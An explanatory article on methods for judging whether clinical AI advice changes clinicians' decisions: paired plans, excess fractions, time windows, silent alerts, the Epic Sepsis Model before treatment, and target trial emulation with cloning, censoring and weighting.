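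As a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion, the researchers offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia, whether or not the worker had asked for them. On balance, the advice led workers to drop 30 malaria tests, only one of them for a patient who had malaria. It also led them to add 27 anemia tests, which found one case, and 15 urine tests, which found one case. The share of patients with the wrong treatment for these conditions did not change significantly. For the patient with malaria whose test was dropped, the LLM had advised confirming a positive result before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug.

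### Who was right about the Nigerian plans

Three academic physicians in Kano reviewed the written records of 59 patients, with two of them rating each case. They found errors in 63% of the unaided plans. The error rate was about 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. The clinic physicians who treated these patients saw a fall of only 3.6 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers had chosen these patients because the treating physician had rated the unaided plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently, so the results don't describe the whole study.

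Most of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM's advice led workers to change their plans for these patients, and the academics valued the extra care more than the treating physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may know more about long-term risks, or that the treating physicians, having met the patients, may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would succeed. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right, but it does show that a reviewer who has only the notes can judge AI advice much more favorably than a doctor who saw the patient.

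The health workers' attestations about LLM errors depended on how the researchers asked. After each visit, workers could report an error but had to explain it in writing. They reported errors in 0.5% of visits, which is about three. In the survey at the end of their rotations, 10 of the 18 who answered the question agreed that the LLM had made errors. Each visit involved one worker, so probably at least seven of those ten had noticed an error and not reported it. Hospitals that require clinicians to justify an override will probably see some underreporting too.

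### What paired plans cannot show

Paired plans measure changes in a clinician's decisions instead of relying on the clinician's opinion, but they capture the effect of a second look as well as the effect of the advice. Some workers in Kano would probably have changed something if the researchers had only asked them to reread their notes, and no group did so without the LLM. The researchers used another model, GPT-5, to match individual changes to recommendations. This analysis showed that the LLM made 3.8 recommendations per patient and that workers followed 34% of them, so the advice can explain many of the revisions, though perhaps not all.

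Treatment plans can vary even when clinicians have no new information. *Added Value of [18F]PSMA‐1007 PET/CT and PET/MRI* reports on 41 men whose prostate cancer seemed to have returned. Adding a PET scan, which uses a radioactive tracer to locate cancer, to the other images changed the intended treatment for 20 of them (49%). But when a second team read the original images without the PET scan, its plan differed from the first team's for 13 men (32%). One team rereading its own images would probably vary less than two teams do, so the 32% can't simply be subtracted from the 49%. It is still large enough that a before-and-after difference needs a comparison group.

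Writing a plan first may also change how clinicians respond to advice. A clinician who has committed to a diagnosis may defend it, or may think harder than usual because a second opinion is coming. In ordinary practice, the AI's output may have more influence because it is often on the screen before the clinician has formed a view.

A plan also records only what a worker intends to do. The workers in Kano knew that nobody would receive the treatments they wrote down, and no patient was pressing them for antibiotics. Even a real change may not be an improvement. 53% of the LLM's recommendations would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those that workers followed. The workers were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out advice the physician would have agreed with.

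### The National Oncologic PET Registry

American cancer doctors had written before-and-after plans on a much larger scale almost twenty years earlier. Medicare, the US government's insurance program for older people, agreed to pay for PET scans in cancers it had not previously covered if doctors supplied data to a registry. The referring physician filled in a questionnaire about the intended treatment before the scan and another after it. *Impact of positron emission tomography/computed tomography and positron emission tomography (PET) alone* (Hillner, Siegel and colleagues, 2008) reported on the first year, with 22,975 scans at 1,178 centers. Physicians changed their intended management in 36.5% of cases.

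How much of that change the scan caused depends on what would have happened without it. *Relationship Between Cancer Type and Impact of PET and PET/CT* (Hillner, Siegel and colleagues, 2008), by the same team, covers two years of data and 40,863 scans, and reports that 38.0% of plans switched between treatment and no treatment. But for 47.3% of the scans, the physician's plan without PET was to order other imaging, which might have led to the same decision. The paper therefore also reports a share of 14.7%, which attributes none of the changes in those cases to PET. The true share is probably between the two, since other scans would have found some but not all of what PET found.

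The questionnaires recorded physicians' intentions, so the researchers later checked them against Medicare claims (payment records). *Intended versus inferred management after PET for cancer restaging* (Hillner, Tosteson and colleagues, 2013) covered 8,460 patients whose doctors were reassessing a known cancer. *Intended versus inferred care after PET performed for initial staging* (Hillner, Tosteson and colleagues) covered 4,661 patients with a new diagnosis. The table shows how often Medicare had paid for the planned treatment.

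| Planned treatment | Known cancer, claims within 30 days | New diagnosis, claims within 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Drug treatment | 62.0% | 79.3% |
| Radiotherapy | 66.0% | 64.7% |
| Surgery | 45.6% | 63.6% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the 30-day figures cover plans for a single treatment and the 60-day figures include plans that combined several. Combination plans were the least reliable, and only 28% of patients whose doctors planned surgery with another treatment had claims for both. Among patients with a known cancer whose doctors planned only to monitor them, 25.7% still had a claim for treatment within 30 days.

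Some of the mismatch arises because many patients had no Medicare drug insurance records, so their cancer pills didn't appear in the claims. Patients may also refuse chemotherapy or become too ill for it. The wording of the questionnaire caused some of the mismatch too. In *Intended Versus Inferred Treatment After 18F-Fluoride PET*, a 2018 analysis of 9,898 bone scans, Hillner, Hanna and colleagues found that many men with prostate cancer whose doctors planned to watch them kept receiving hormone drugs. The doctors apparently didn't count continuing an existing drug as treatment. Clinicians who attest that an AI "did not change the plan" could misunderstand the question in the same way.

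Medicare was not persuaded that changes in physicians' plans were enough evidence to cover a scan. In 2010 it asked whether bone scans with the tracer sodium fluoride led to more appropriate care, better quality of life or longer survival. The registry's physicians reported changing their plans after roughly 30% to 55% of these scans, depending on the cancer and the reason for the scan. But *Positron Emission Tomography (NaF-18) to Identify Bone Metastasis of Cancer* (2015), a decision memo from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, concluded that no published study had answered the question, and extended the data collection for two years. The agency then refused to cover the scans, according to Health Imaging's *CMS denies coverage for NaF PET exams leaving experts, imaging groups confused*.

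The argument for the registry's method was reasonable. If a scan is accurate and guidelines say clearly what to do at each stage of a cancer, a doctor who changes the plan after the scan is probably changing it for the better. This works well for early lung cancer, where doctors agree on surgery, and less well for prostate cancer, where they often don't. The argument is also harder to apply to AI advice, because it depends on accuracy and the quality of AI advice varies from case to case.

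### How many matches the advice caused

Some hospitals may prefer to skip the questionnaires and count how often clinicians' decisions match the AI's advice. Matches are easy to count, but a clinician who agrees with the software may have reached the same decision independently. In the sepsis experiment with 228 critical care physicians, the researchers first ran their software on the records of 6,928 earlier patients, whose doctors had never seen it. Its recommendations matched those doctors' decisions about fluids 67.6% of the time and about vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure, 90.5% of the time.

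Estimating how many matches the advice caused requires the match rate without advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* reports this rate from its main experiment. Each physician decided on treatment for four to six difficult cases, and the software gave advice on all but one, chosen at random. Physicians who saw a single recommended plan for fluids and vasopressors over the next four hours chose that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% of decisions made without advice.

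The excess fraction is the share of matches that would not have occurred without the advice:

excess fraction = (match rate with advice − match rate without advice) ÷ match rate with advice

= (26.8 − 8.0) ÷ 26.8 ≈ 0.70

In 1,000 decisions with advice, about 268 would match the software's plan. About 80 of those would have matched without the advice, so the advice accounts for the other 188, or 70% of the matches.

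The calculation requires the decisions with and without advice to be comparable, which the random choice of the unaided case makes likely. For 70% to be the exact figure, the advice must also never have put a physician off a plan they would otherwise have chosen, which randomization cannot guarantee. If some physicians distrusted AI and switched plans when it recommended the one they intended, fewer than 80 of the 268 matches would have happened anyway, and the advice caused more than 70% of them. So 70% is a minimum, for the same reason that at least 60% of the headache recoveries in the aspirin trial were due to aspirin.

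The estimate is also imprecise, because the unaided rate of 8.0% comes from only 18 of 225 decisions. If the true unaided rate were 11%, the excess fraction would be 59%. The excess fraction also depends on the format of the advice. Physicians who saw two or three options to consider chose one of them in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians, which gives an excess fraction of 59%.

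A high excess fraction doesn't mean that the advice was good. In the experiment, the single recommendation shifted physicians' choices toward it about as much when it was poor as when it was good. The fraction would be much lower in easy cases. If clinicians followed the software 70% of the time and would have done the same thing 60% of the time without it, the excess fraction would be only 14%. A hospital can estimate the unaided rate by running the software for a while without displaying its output, or by withholding the output for a random sample of patients.

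### Influence without agreement

Advice can also change a decision without the decision matching it. In the sepsis experiment, 56.3% of the physicians' decisions were among the treatments that the expert panel rated best. If the physicians had always followed the single recommendation, 31.8% would have been. The researchers attribute much of the difference to what they call advice adaptation, in which the advice leads a physician to reconsider the case and move partway toward the recommendation without accepting it.

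Their evidence is the share of physicians who chose a neighboring plan, one that matched the software on either fluids or vasopressors and was one step away on the other. Overall, that share was 33% both with and without the advice. But it fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the recommendation was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor, though the rise, unlike the fall, could be due to chance (p = 0.09). In the case of a 63-year-old woman with sepsis from a kidney infection, physicians who saw the recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to give fluid first and add a vasopressor only if the fluid failed. The software couldn't recommend conditional plans, so a log of matches would have recorded every physician who chose this one as ignoring the software.

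Adapting the advice may help less in other settings, because when the advice in this study was poor, plans close to the recommended one were much more likely than distant ones to be among the best. If the best treatments had been far from the advice, moving partway toward it would have led to worse choices. The researchers also added this analysis after collecting the data, and it rests on six cases. Physicians who saw the single recommendation chose the best treatments more often than unaided physicians, who did so 47.1% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

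The physicians' own accounts fit the pattern. After each case, they could tick any of eight ways the AI might have influenced them. Those who saw a single recommendation were more likely to say it had given them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Asking clinicians about specific kinds of influence right after the decision seems more informative than asking generally whether the AI helped.

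Warnings can also steer physicians away from good treatments. A third group of physicians saw only the software's advice on which treatments to avoid. When it warned against a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The record for such a patient would show the treatment chosen, but not that the software had warned against a better one.

The effect of reassurance is even harder to observe. Suppose the software had missed the invented patient's nodule. A radiologist who would normally have looked twice at that part of the lung might have seen that the AI had flagged nothing and moved on. There would be no alert to confirm or override, and the radiologist would probably not remember having looked less carefully. To detect the effect, researchers would have to compare how often radiologists miss nodules with and without the software, and include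 the scans it cleared.

Software that reorders a queue affects patients about whom it made no recommendation. If a radiologist needs ten minutes for each scan and a program moves one urgent scan ahead of twelve others, the urgent patient gets a result two hours sooner and each of the other twelve waits ten minutes longer. A log of the alert would show the two hours saved, but the delays would appear only in the other patients' waiting times, and one of those patients may have had a bleed that the software missed.

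## Time windows: what closeness in time can show

Many evaluations of alerts have neither attestations nor paired plans, so they rely on timestamps. They usually count any relevant action within a fixed period after the alert, called a time window, as a response. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* used a window that closed at the end of the following day. Primary care physicians opened 799 alerts and took some action within the window after 538 of them (67.3%).

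Physicians also acted after 64.4% of the alerts that only gave information, so that high response rate does not by itself show that the recommendations prompted the actions. The figures for laboratory actions are more informative. Physicians took one after 35.5% of the alerts that recommended a test and after 16.9% of the information-only alerts. The study did not arrange for the patients in the two groups to be alike, but if they were, nearly half of the apparent responses to test recommendations would have happened without the recommendation.

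### How often a window credits coincidence

Suppose clinicians take some action, such as ordering a blood test, at a constant rate of r per hour whether or not an alert appears. The chance that they don't take it in a given minute is 1 − r/60. A window of w hours contains 60w minutes, so the chance of no action in the whole window is (1 − r/60) multiplied by itself 60w times, which is very close to exp(−rw). The chance of seeing at least one action by coincidence is therefore:

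P = 1 − exp(−rw)

At 5% per hour, this comes to about 14% in 3 hours and 70% in 24 hours. The table adds an alert that prompts an immediate action for 10 of every 100 patients, while clinicians treat the other 90 at the usual rate. The last column gives the excess fraction for actions within each window.

| Window | Action without the alert | Action with the alert | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
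| 1 hour | 4.9% | 14.4% | 66% |
| 3 hours | 13.9% | 22.5% | 38% |
| 6 hours | 25.9% | 33.3% | 22% |
| 12 hours | 45.1% | 50.6% | 11% |
| 24 hours | 69.9% | 72.9% | 4% |

The alert is equally effective in every row. With a 24-hour window, an evaluator who credits every action to the alert would report a 73% response rate, but the alert accounts for 3 percentage points of that. Of the 10 patients for whom it prompted action, 7 would have had the same action within the day anyway. The alert still led to earlier action for those 7, which may matter a great deal in sepsis, so evaluators also need to compare the time to action.

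A very short window, by contrast, misses the doctor who reads the alert and places the order four hours later. No single length suits every alert, and an evaluator who tries several can pick the one that makes the software look best. Setting the window in advance, as Kirchhoff and colleagues propose, prevents this.

Real rates are often much higher than 5% per hour, and they are not constant. In the intensive care unit in Bern, 60% of randomly chosen moments were followed by a lactate test within four hours, equivalent to a constant rate of about 23% per hour. A 24-hour window there would record a test after almost every alarm. Alarms and tests both become more frequent as a patient gets worse, so a background rate averaged over the whole stay is likely to be too low for the hours after an alarm. It is better to measure the rate in those hours.

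### Subtracting the background with silent alerts

A silent alert is one that the software computes and logs but does not show. Clinicians therefore act without its help, but for the same kind of patient and at the same kind of moment as when an alert is shown.

The method also works for advice that people write. *Data from: Early, individualized recommendations for hospitalized patients with acute kidney injury* (2026) describes a trial at seven American hospitals in which a physician and a pharmacist wrote recommendations for 4,003 patients whose kidneys had suddenly begun to fail. The researchers randomized each patient only after the note was complete, and delivered the notes for half of them. Within 24 hours, clinicians had carried out 33.8% of the delivered recommendations and 24.3% of the undelivered ones. Using a time window alone would mean attributing all of the 33.8% to the team,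 but the excess fraction (the difference between the two rates, divided by 33.8%) was only 28%.

Background rates can also be very low. In *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, alerts pointed out diagnoses missing from patients' problem lists. Clinicians added the diagnosis in 22.1% of cases when the alert appeared and in 2.3% when the system logged it without showing it. Busy clinicians seldom update a problem list unprompted, so crediting the alert with every diagnosis added within a set time after it would have been nearly right.

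*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) tested machine-learning software that predicts septic shock, a severe form of sepsis, in children. The study took place in four emergency departments and aimed to get more children treated before shock began. During comparison periods, the software ran silently, without showing clinicians its predictions. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 1,331 visits, early treatment occurred in 39.0% of those with visible support and 38.9% of those with silent support. Without the silent periods, a hospital might have reported that clinicians responded to the software in 39% of cases.

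| Advice | Action when clinicians saw it | Action when they did not | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing diagnosis | 22.1% | 2.3% | 90% |
| Choose a better antibiotic for sinusitis | 30% | 7% | 77% |
| Change care for failing kidneys | 33.8% | 24.3% | 28% |
| Treat a child at risk of septic shock | 39.0% | 38.9% | Less than 1% |

The sinusitis figures come from *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, in which the alert ran silently for a period and was then switched on. Anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the difference. As a check, the researchers also measured supportive care for sinusitis, which they did not expect the alert to affect. It rose from 66% to 71%, a change that chance could easily explain, so there was probably no general improvement in care large enough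 to explain the result.

Even in a randomized trial, a doctor who learns from the visible alerts may treat patients with silent alerts differently, which makes the alert look less useful than it is. The patients who trigger alerts can also change. The sinusitis alert went off less often over time after the researchers switched it on, perhaps because prescribers had learned what it recommended. Comparing only each patient's first alert avoids part of this problem, because nothing the software showed earlier in that patient's stay can have affected it.

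### Comparing the hours before the alert

If doctors have always been able to see the software's alerts, researchers can compare the window after each alert with an equally long window before it. Suppose the software raises 1,000 alerts. Doctors order a lactate test in the three hours before 140 of the alerts and in the three hours after 230 of them, so the alerts appear to have caused 90 orders. But if the patients were deteriorating, doctors might have placed 200 orders in the later window without the alerts, in which case the alerts caused only 30.

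Comparing prescriptions before and after an alert can also make the alert appear to discourage treatment. Some models use doctors' orders as inputs, so prescribing an antibiotic can raise the patient's risk score and set off the alert. The prescription then falls in the window before the alert, and no new one appears in the window after it because the patient already has the drug.

### Order, and the Epic Sepsis Model

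Closeness in time doesn't show which event came first. An antibiotic order placed two minutes before an alert is as close to it as one placed two minutes after, but the alert could have prompted only the later order.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examines the order of predictions and treatment for the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. The study covered 77,582 adult hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. Patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of them (4.9%). The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and the hospital set the alert threshold at 6.

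Researchers usually test such models on predictions made before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, but doctors often act on a suspicion before then. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, they had already ordered a lactate test, a blood culture, antibiotics or intravenous fluids. Kamran and colleagues treated the first of these orders as the moment clinicians recognized the problem, and tested the model three times, each time with an earlier cut-off.

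| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

These AUCs are based on each hospitalization's highest score, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The 95% confidence interval for the last AUC was 0.46 to 0.48. The last column also suggests that, before doctors acted, flagged patients were no more likely than others to develop sepsis, because 5% is about the share of all the hospitalizations that involved it.

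The model used antibiotics as an input, which suggests that it was partly detecting doctors' suspicions of sepsis. That probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because less information is available early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its performance also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so part of the Epic model's larger fall probably came from sepsis being harder to predict early.

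Later accounts have misreported these figures. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, a University of Michigan news article about the study, gives them as 87%, 62% and 53% and omits 0.47. The 0.53 comes from a separate analysis that excluded only predictions made after a blood culture order. In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) writes that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, falling to 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis. But an AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, not the share it identifies. The model flagged 79% of sepsis cases in the analysis with an AUC of 0.87 and 38% in the one with an AUC of 0.62. The 0.62 also includes predictions made after clinicians had begun to act.

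### What has happened to the model since

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Its AUC before patients met the sepsis criteria ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Excluding predictions made after the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order lowered the range only to 0.80 to 0.90. The model's correct flags came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site. The 2024 result therefore does not describe the current version, but in August 2025 more than 100 organizations were still using the original, compared with 95 on the new one.

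The alerts were live in this study, and its definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompted a doctor to order both could have created the case it seemed to predict. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

Running the model silently avoids the problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, stored the second version's scores for 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system without showing them to clinicians. The AUC was 0.89 for the same definition of sepsis, and 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order. Excluding predictions made after cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUC, but this cut-off probably removed very few predictions, because the researchers dated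 the start of sepsis from the first qualifying culture or antibiotic.

The good results also depend on allowing a long time between the prediction and sepsis. Researchers typically judge the model by each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, even if that score came days earlier. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version with this method, but 0.62 when every prediction is judged separately. In Wong and colleagues' study, staff would have had to evaluate 4 to 8 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis at some point in the stay, and 24 to 69 to find one who developed it within four hours.

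### Why windows fail for slow outcomes

In the invented nodule case, a 90-day window would end before the missed six-month scan and the cancer found at twenty months. It would also not distinguish this patient from one whose six-month scan is already booked.

A 24-month window would include the cancer, but also many events unrelated to the recommendation, such as the many deaths from other causes among the Danish nodule patients. The background formula also applies to slow events. If patients have chest CT scans for unrelated reasons at a rate of 2% per month, 33% will have had one within twenty months, and each scan could be mistaken for the recommended follow-up.

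The window for the scan can be set around the date in the advice. Counting only scans between the fifth and ninth months would reduce coincidental matches to about 8%. The cancer has no such date, so its window has to stay wide. Comparing patients who had the scan with those who didn't also introduces immortal time bias, because the scanned patients must have lived long enough to be scanned. Outcomes that are years away need methods other than a longer window.

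### What timing can rule out

Timing evidence is strongest when it shows that a recommendation did not lead to an action. If an order came before the alert, the alert did not prompt it, provided the clocks agree and the clinician had not seen the software's output some other way. If no action follows within any reasonable window, as in the nodule case, the recommendation did not lead to one.

The same reasoning applies to the hospital-wide figures from Michigan. In about 80% of sepsis cases, the model's score had not reached the alert threshold when clinicians placed their first order, so an alert cannot have prompted that order. A later alert may still have sped up another step, such as giving antibiotics after a lactate test. In the other 20%, the score crossed the threshold first, so an alert could have prompted the order. Finding out whether it did would require a comparison with similar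 patients whose alerts were not shown to clinicians.

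## Trial emulation: imitating a trial with routine records

A hospital that has always shown its alerts lacks the fair comparison group that silent alerts provide. Its records cover only patients whose clinicians could see the AI's output and decided for themselves whom to treat and when. Trial emulation, also called target trial emulation, uses such records to imitate a randomized trial. Researchers first write the protocol of the trial that would answer their question, using only information in the records, and then follow it as closely as the data allow.

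Trial emulation mainly guards against mistakes in timing. *Identifying and avoiding design-related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 200 observational drug studies. More than 75% contained at least one avoidable mistake about when patients became eligible, when their treatment was assigned or when follow-up started.

### Which groups to compare

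The protocol has to say what the trial would compare. An alert allows at least three comparisons, which answer different questions.

| Comparison | What it estimates | Main difficulty with routine records |
|---|---|---|
| AI available or not | The effect of installing the system, including on patients who never trigger an alert | Other things also differ between the periods or hospitals |
| Alert shown or not | The effect of displaying the alert to clinicians | Software normally shows every alert, so there are few hidden ones |
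| Alert acted on or not | The effect of a prompt response once an alert has appeared | Clinicians have reasons for responding to some patients and not others |

Studies often compare outcomes with and without an AI tool available, and these comparisons are easily misread. Perry (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* that mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% at 11 hospitals where Epic's deterioration score alerted rapid response teams. A drop like that includes the effect of anything else that changed at those hospitals.

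Another study matched more than 1.5 million patients who had a colonoscopy between 2015 and 2019 with as many who had one between 2022 and 2025. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* presents the differences between the groups as an association with AI, but the researchers compared periods, not patients examined with and without AI. AGA's *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports that adenomas, growths that can become cancer, were detected in 3.6% of patients in the later period. Endoscopists normally find them in a quarter or more of patients of that age, so the records probably missed most adenomas.

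Estimating the effect of showing an alert requires patients whose alerts were generated but not shown. The *Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes a trial in which 45 hospital wards switched on a sepsis alert in stages, with the software running silently in each ward until then. The alert was an electronic screening tool, not an AI model. Routine records seldom contain a similar group, because the software alerts on every patient above the threshold and on nobody below it. Emulation needs overlap, meaning that similar patients could have ended up in either group. Unless an outage hid some alerts, researchers usually have to use another comparison, such as patients just above the threshold with those just below it.

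Almost any hospital's records contain alerts that clinicians acted on and alerts that they didn't, so this comparison is the easiest to make. It is also the least informative about the AI, because a clinician who responded within an hour might have noticed the patient just as quickly without the alert.

### The protocol for a sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether responding to a sepsis alert within three hours saves lives. The table shows the trial it would run and how it could imitate each part using its records.

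| Component | Hypothetical trial | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with their first alert of the stay who are not yet on antibiotics | The same criteria, using only data recorded before the alert |
| Strategies | A clinician confirms the alert and starts treatment within three hours, or does not | The alert log and drug orders show which strategy each patient's care matched |
| Assignment | Random | Clinicians chose, so the analysis has to adjust for their reasons |
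| Time zero | The alert, when randomization also takes place | The alert's timestamp |
| Follow-up | Thirty days from the alert | The same |
| Outcome | Death from any cause | Hospital records joined to a death registry |
| Effect | The difference in deaths if every patient received one strategy instead of the other | The same |
| Analysis | Compare the groups, allowing for patients whose care departed from the assigned strategy | Clone, censor and weight, adjusting for severity at the time of the alert |

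Time zero is the moment when a patient becomes eligible and follow-up starts. Randomization sets it in a trial, but researchers using routine records have to choose it. Most mistakes come from choosing different moments for eligibility and the start of follow-up.

Eligibility criteria should include only patients for whom either strategy is reasonable, since no trial would enroll people for whom one option was clearly harmful. *Opportunities, challenges and future perspectives for target trial emulation in critical care* makes this point about ventilated patients. In the sepsis example, the criteria should exclude patients already on antibiotics, who have nothing to gain from a prompt response to the alert.

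Limiting the study to first alerts matters because patients who have had several alerts must have survived the earlier ones. A similar mistake once made hormone therapy appear to protect women against heart disease. A 1996 study found less coronary heart disease among women already taking it than among women who were not, but women who had become ill soon after starting therapy were less likely to be in the study. A later randomized trial found more heart disease with the treatment. Hansford and colleagues describe a 2008 reanalysis of the 1996 study's data that compared women who had just started therapy with those who had not, and found an increase in risk similar to the trial's.

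Using only first alerts can discard a lot of data. Researchers can instead start a new imitation trial each hour or day, enroll whoever is eligible at that point, and pool the results. An analysis of statins and cancer used this approach after earlier studies had reported that long-term users had 77% lower odds of lung cancer than non-users. Those studies had classified people by how long they ended up taking the drug. The new analysis compared people starting a statin with people not starting one in a sequence of trials, and found a hazard ratio for cancer of 1.02. A hazard ratio is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another, so 1.02 means practically no effect.

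The analysis then has to adjust for confounders. Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, warn against adjusting for anything that the treatment itself may have changed. For example, the analysis should adjust for a lactate level measured before the alert, but not for one measured two hours later, because the later value may already reflect the treatment and adjusting for it could hide a real benefit.

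### How an ineffective response can appear to save lives

Suppose a hospital's software flags 1,000 patients, and responding to the alerts doesn't change any patient's outcome. Thirty patients die before any clinician could have responded. Clinicians confirm the alerts for 600 of the other 970 within three hours. Later, 10% of those 600 die, as do 10% of the remaining 370.

| Group | Patients | Deaths before anyone could respond | Later deaths | Mortality |
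|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert confirmed | 600 | 0 | 60 | 10% |
| Alert not confirmed | 400 | 30 | 37 | 16.75% |

Confirming the alert seems to prevent two deaths in every five only because of the 30 early deaths. These can only fall in the unconfirmed group, because a patient has to be alive for someone to confirm the alert. Epidemiologists call the period between the alert and the confirmation immortal time, since nobody in the confirmed group can die during it, and they call the resulting error immortal time bias.

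The bias can be large in real data. Hansford and colleagues describe a study that estimated the effect of a second course of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in several ways. An analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, which would mean the treatment cut the death rate by almost half. Emulating the design of an existing trial gave 1.12, with a confidence interval that included no effect, and this agreed with the trial's result.

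Immortal time bias also grows with the time allowed for treatment to begin. Doutreligne and colleagues tested this on intensive care records from a Boston hospital, where 3,559 patients with sepsis received albumin, a blood protein, along with ordinary intravenous fluids, and 14,862 received only the fluids. Pooled randomized trials had found that adding albumin does not change average mortality. When the researchers allowed too long for albumin to start, the bias appeared.

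### Cloning, censoring and weighting

A grace period is a fixed time after time zero, three hours in the example, in which a clinician may start the treatment and still count as following the strategy. During this period, an untreated patient is compatible with both strategies, so it isn't yet clear which group the patient belongs to.

Researchers solve this by copying each of the 1,000 records and assigning one copy to "confirm within three hours" and the other to "do not confirm within three hours". They follow each copy until the patient's care stops matching its strategy, then censor it, meaning they drop it from the study. If a clinician confirms the alert within three hours, they censor the "do not confirm" copy at that moment. If three hours pass without a confirmation, they censor the "confirm" copy.

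The 30 patients who died early were still compatible with both strategies, so their deaths count in both groups. The remaining copies then need more weight, because they also represent the dropped ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all the confirmations came after the 30 deaths.

| Strategy | Early deaths | Copies left | Weight of each | Later deaths, weighted | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
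| Confirm | 30 | 600 | 970 ÷ 600 = 1.62 | 60 × 1.62 = 97 | 127 |
| Do not confirm | 30 | 370 | 970 ÷ 370 = 2.62 | 37 × 2.62 = 97 | 127 |

Mortality is 12.7% under both strategies, so the false benefit has disappeared. In real data, confirmations and deaths happen throughout the three hours, so researchers recalculate the weights at successive points in that period.

Equal weights worked here because the confirmed and unconfirmed patients were equally ill. Suppose instead that 370 of the 970 were severely ill, with a 20% risk of death, and the other 600 had a 5% risk. Clinicians confirmed the alerts for 300 of the severely ill and 300 of the rest. The confirmed group then has 75 deaths among 600 patients and the unconfirmed group 29 among 370. With one weight for each group, as before, mortality is 15.1% with confirmation and 10.6% without, so responding to the alert looks harmful. If the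 records include severity, the researchers can calculate separate weights for severe and milder cases, and both figures become 13.4%. If they don't, cloning and censoring remove the immortal time, but responding to the alert still falsely looks harmful.

A study of chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery tested the method on real patients. Earlier observational research had suggested that shorter courses greatly worsened survival, and the researchers got a hazard ratio of 3.33 when they repeated that approach. With cloning, censoring and weighting, they got 0.96, the same as the randomized trial. The emulation was much less precise than the trial, with a confidence interval from 0.43 to 2.14.

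### The TREWS sepsis study

TREWS, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, is a machine-learning system developed at Johns Hopkins that a community hospital began using in 2017. Its best-known evaluation, which Adams and colleagues published in 2022, compared alerts clinicians acted on with alerts they didn't. The system monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. A clinician confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them.

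After adjustment for presentation and severity of illness, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed in time, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026) add in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* that the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter.

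Immortal time probably explains only a small part of this result. The two percentages imply that about 14.4% of the promptly confirmed patients died, compared with 17.6% of the others. For immortal time alone to create this difference, about 100 of the 2,657 other patients would have had to die within three hours of the alert. That would be more than a fifth of that group's deaths, which seems too many.

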